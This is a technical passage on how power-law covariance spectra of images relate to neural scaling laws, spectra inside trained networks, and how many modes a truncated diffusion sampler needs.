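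The scaling law breaks down if the power law ends. Once N and T both exceed M, a learner with noise-free labels can find the target exactly, and the loss drops to zero. For a linear model of CIFAR-10, this would happen at 3,072 modes at the latest. Nonlinear features postpone the breakdown. When Maloney and colleagues passed 15,000 CIFAR-10 images through a random ReLU layer, adding features lengthened the power-law part of the spectrum until the number of images became the limit. Hillman found a similar extension with 10,000 random features.

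The solvable model omits this nonlinear step by giving the data a very large M from the start, so it assumes the extension instead of deriving it. The tests of the loss formula also used simulated data, so they support the mathematics but don't show that networks trained on photographs follow it.

### What else sets the exponent

The spectrum is only one influence on how fast the loss falls. Paquette and colleagues also name the complexity of the target, the learning algorithm and the way networks learn features.

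The target's influence is easy to calculate. Suppose the squared weight of the target on mode n varies as n^(−b), and a model has learned the first N modes exactly. Its remaining loss is

Σ_{n>N} λ_n w_n² ∝ Σ_{n>N} n^(−(α+b)) ∝ N^(−(α+b−1))

Equal weights mean b = 0, which gives the exponent α − 1 again. At α = 1.3, doubling N then removes 19% of the loss. If b = 1, the target depends mostly on the leading modes, and doubling N removes 59%. If b = −0.2, the weights increase towards the trailing modes, and doubling N removes only 7%. If the target depends only on the first 50 modes, the loss does not follow a power law, because it reaches zero at N = 50.

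Two tasks on the same photographs can therefore scale quite differently. Reconstruction fits the equal-weights assumption because squared error counts every mode in proportion to its variance. Classification may not, since Balestriero and LeCun's classifier did better with trailing modes than with leading modes that held far more variance.

The learning algorithm matters because Maloney and colleagues solve for the best weights directly, as if training had run forever. Under gradient descent, a linear model needs a time proportional to 1/λ_n to learn mode n. By training time τ it has learned a number of modes proportional to τ^(1/α), so with equal target weights its loss falls as

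L ∝ τ^(−(α−1)/α)

At α = 1.3, doubling the training time removes about 15% of the loss. Newton's method learns all modes at the same rate, so its loss would not follow this law on the same data.

### Spectra inside networks

The later layers of a deep network receive the outputs of earlier layers rather than pixels, so the pixel spectrum would be a poor guide to how the whole network scales if each layer changed the exponent. Paquette and colleagues prove that one random layer preserves the exponent in the following sense.

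The input is Gaussian, with v values and an eigenvalue exponent α above 1. The layer multiplies it by a table of random Gaussian numbers to get d outputs and applies a polynomial of degree p to each. With high probability, the n-th eigenvalue of the outputs is then, up to constant factors,

(log^(p−1)(n + 1) / n)^α

for n up to about d / log^(p+1)(d). For the remaining ranks, the exponent is still α but the logarithmic factors are less certain. The theorem requires v to be somewhat larger than d^(1/p). With p = 2, slightly more than 100 inputs can therefore support a power law across 10,000 outputs.

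The logarithm comes from counting products. Squaring a random mixture of coefficients produces products of pairs, and the product of the coefficients on modes i and j has a variance proportional to (i · j)^(−α). There are 236 pairs with i < j and i · j ≤ 100, and 3,519 with i < j and i · j ≤ 1,000. So as the variance falls by a factor of 10^α, the rank rises about 15-fold instead of tenfold. For α = 1.3, this gives a local exponent of 1.11, which slowly returns to 1.3 at high ranks.

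This correction is large enough to affect measurements. For an input exponent of 1.31, Paquette and colleagues calculated exponents of 1.06 to 1.17 over ranks 11 to 200 after a quadratic or cubic layer. For the cubic y³, the local slope approaches the theorem's value only at ranks of a billion or more, so the exponent is preserved only in a limit that no practical layer reaches.

The theorem does not cover ReLU, but simulations suggest that ReLU behaves similarly. The input does not seem to need to be Gaussian either. The outputs of a random ReLU layer had the same spectrum, to within a few percent, for CIFAR-10 images as for Gaussian noise with the same covariance. With a cubic layer, the CIFAR-10 spectrum was up to 30% higher than the Gaussian one.

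Paquette and colleagues also measured the exponent in every layer of three kinds of network, before and after training them to classify CIFAR-10. One kind is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is fully connected, and the other two are convolutional. All the fits cover ranks 11 to 200, where the images themselves have an exponent of 1.35.

| Network | Lowest exponent in any layer, random weights | Lowest exponent in any layer, trained | Last layer, trained | Test accuracy |
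|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU MLP | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.53 | 58% |
| VGG-style network | 1.05 | 0.56 | 1.46 | 87% |
| ResNet-20 | 1.13 | 0.33 | 1.40 | 84% |

Every layer had a spectrum close to a power law in this range, but the exponents varied widely. In random MLPs, the exponent fell layer by layer. The logarithmic correction could explain this, since a single random ReLU or tanh layer lowered the measured exponent by up to 0.26. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales each layer's outputs, also lowered the fourth layer's exponent from 0.95 to 0.70.

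Training changed the spectra much more. In the middle of ResNet-20, the exponent fell from 1.35 to 0.33, which is far more than the logarithmic correction can explain. The correction can't explain the steeper spectra in the last layers either, because it only flattens a spectrum. At an exponent of 0.33, a mode with twice the rank has only a fifth less variance, so keeping only the first few hundred modes could discard a large part of the signal.

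The MLP had the steepest last-layer spectrum and the worst accuracy, so steepness there is not a measure of quality. The fits also leave out the leading modes that carry the class averages, the part of the spectrum most directly tied to the task. The pixel exponent is a reasonable input to a theory of random features, but a theory of trained networks has to account for how training changes the exponent.

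### Cutting modes from a diffusion sampler

Discarding the tail reduces the computation needed to generate an image, because the model generates fewer modes. A truncated sampler generates K modes by diffusion and fills the others with random noise. Karimian and colleagues asked how large K has to be.

They allow for noise in the output, with variance η² along every mode, and compare the sampler's pictures with real ones given the same noise. The loss of modes with variance far below η² should then be hard to notice. They measure error by the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If a picture is drawn from one of the two distributions, chosen with equal probability, the best possible classifier identifies the right distribution with probability (1 + error)/2.

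For Gaussian data, the error from the omitted modes depends on

G = √(Σ_{n>K} g_n²), with g_n = λ_n / (λ_n + η²)

where g_n is the optimal shrinkage factor for a denoiser at that noise level. Karimian and colleagues prove that the error lies between 1/100 and 3/2 of G, with G capped at 1. In their simulations it was 0.28 to 0.30 times G when G was small. The lower bound applies even if the sampler generates the other K modes perfectly.

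Dropping every mode whose variance is below η² discards useful information, because a power law has many modes just below the noise. Suppose k modes are above it and α is 1.5. The next k modes each have at least 2^(−1.5), or 35%, of the noise variance, so g_n is at least 0.26 for each. Their combined contribution to G is at least 0.26√k, which grows with k. Each of these coefficients provides little evidence about an image's class, but a classifier can combine the evidence from all of them.

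In simulation, with α = 1.5 and 16 modes above the noise, the rule left an error of 0.57, which is large enough for the best classifier to be right 78% of the time. With 256 modes above the noise, the error was at least 0.99 for every exponent tested. The rule gets worse as the output gets finer because less noise means more modes on both sides of the cut.

To find how many modes are enough, note that g_n is close to λ_n/η² far below the noise. With λ_n = C n^(−α), the sum of squares becomes

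Σ_{n>K} g_n² ≈ (C/η²)² K^(−(2α−1)) / (2α − 1)

Requiring the error to be at most ε gives

K ∝ (C / (η²ε))^(2/(2α−1))

Karimian and colleagues prove that this growth rate is sufficient and necessary, provided that K is at most half the number of modes. For α = 1.5, 16 modes above the noise and an error of 0.05, their explicit formula gives 320 modes, and the simulated error at that point was 0.039. Mode 320 has about 1% of the noise variance.

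This criterion still gives the tail less weight than squared error does, because it sums the squares of the tail's small eigenvalues. At α = 1.3, halving the error under this criterion takes about 2.4 times as many modes, whereas halving the squared error, which is the variance left over, takes ten times as many.

Karimian and colleagues compared several rules for choosing K on simulated Gaussian data with exact power-law spectra and 262,144 dimensions. The 135 cases combine three exponents, five noise levels and nine target errors. The tail-budget rule uses the eigenvalues and the noise level to add up the expected error from the omitted modes, and picks the smallest K that keeps this total within the target.

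| Rule | Cases that met the target | Median number of modes kept, relative to the minimum needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep modes above the noise | 1% | 0.03 |
| Keep 95% of the variance | 36% | 0.35 |
| Keep 99% of the variance | 64% | 4.1 |
| Keep 99.9% of the variance | 90% | 30 |
| Power-law formula for K | 100% | 1.26 |
| Tail budget | 100% | 1.25 |

The variance rules do badly because they ignore the noise level and the target error. They keep too few modes when the output has to be precise and too many when it does not. In one case, the 99.9% rule kept about 47,000 times as many modes as necessary.

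The tail-budget rule's perfect score depends on the data being Gaussian. In a more realistic test, Karimian and colleagues fitted mixtures of 32 Gaussians to 8-pixel colour patches from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and treated the mixtures as the true data. The tail-budget rule met 47 of 60 targets, and its worst error was 1.78 times the target. It failed only at low noise, where the mixtures differed most from a single Gaussian. The noise-level rule met 6 targets. The power-law formula met all 60, but in 12 of them it kept every mode, because the fitted power law overestimates the variance beyond about rank 100. None of these tests involved training a sampler.

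The theorem also applies only to samplers that fill the omitted modes with noise of variance η². For Gaussian data, giving each omitted coefficient a variance of λ_n + η² instead would remove the error without any diffusion along those modes, because the modes are independent. In photographs, this change would restore the right amount of fine detail but not its alignment with edges. The theorem therefore quantifies the error from ignoring the tail's variance, which is different from the error of modelling the tail crudely.

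Total variation is also a demanding standard because it counts any difference an ideal classifier could find, including differences in faint grain that no viewer would notice.

### Smooth loss without useful features

One objection to linking spectra with scaling laws is that a power-law covariance may explain why loss falls smoothly as models grow, but not why they learn useful representations. In Maloney and colleagues' model, the random features stay fixed during training, yet the loss still follows a scaling law. Gaussian noise with the same spectrum as photographs would give the same curve, although it contains nothing to recognise. On this view, a smooth loss curve is not evidence that a model has learned anything useful, and useful features must be explained by structure that the covariance matrix leaves out.

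Much of the evidence from images suggests that a model can score well on a measure dominated by variance without capturing what the pictures show. Balestriero and LeCun's paired autoencoders could match in reconstruction error and still differ widely in classification accuracy. Maillard and Goldt's linear models converged just as well on phase-scrambled faces as on real ones.

But the objection may overstate how much of the loss curves covariance explains. The claim that only the spectrum matters holds for random features and an evenly spread target. Networks that learn their features can do better on photographs than the covariance allows. The U-Net trained to denoise CIFAR-10 pictures passed that limit after only about 1,000 steps, so structure beyond the covariance was already affecting the loss.

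Covariance does have some bearing on useful learning. Class means and covariances were enough for the first stage of learning in Refinetti and colleagues' classifier, though they cannot be computed from the covariance matrix of the whole collection alone. Karkada and colleagues predicted kernel learning curves from the overall covariance, but they also needed the labels.

A direct test would be to train the same kind of network at several sizes, once on photographs and once on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance, and compare how fast the denoising loss falls with size. Equal exponents would support the covariance explanation of the loss curves. If the exponents differed, that would mean the rate also depends on structure that the covariance doesn't capture, such as edges and objects.
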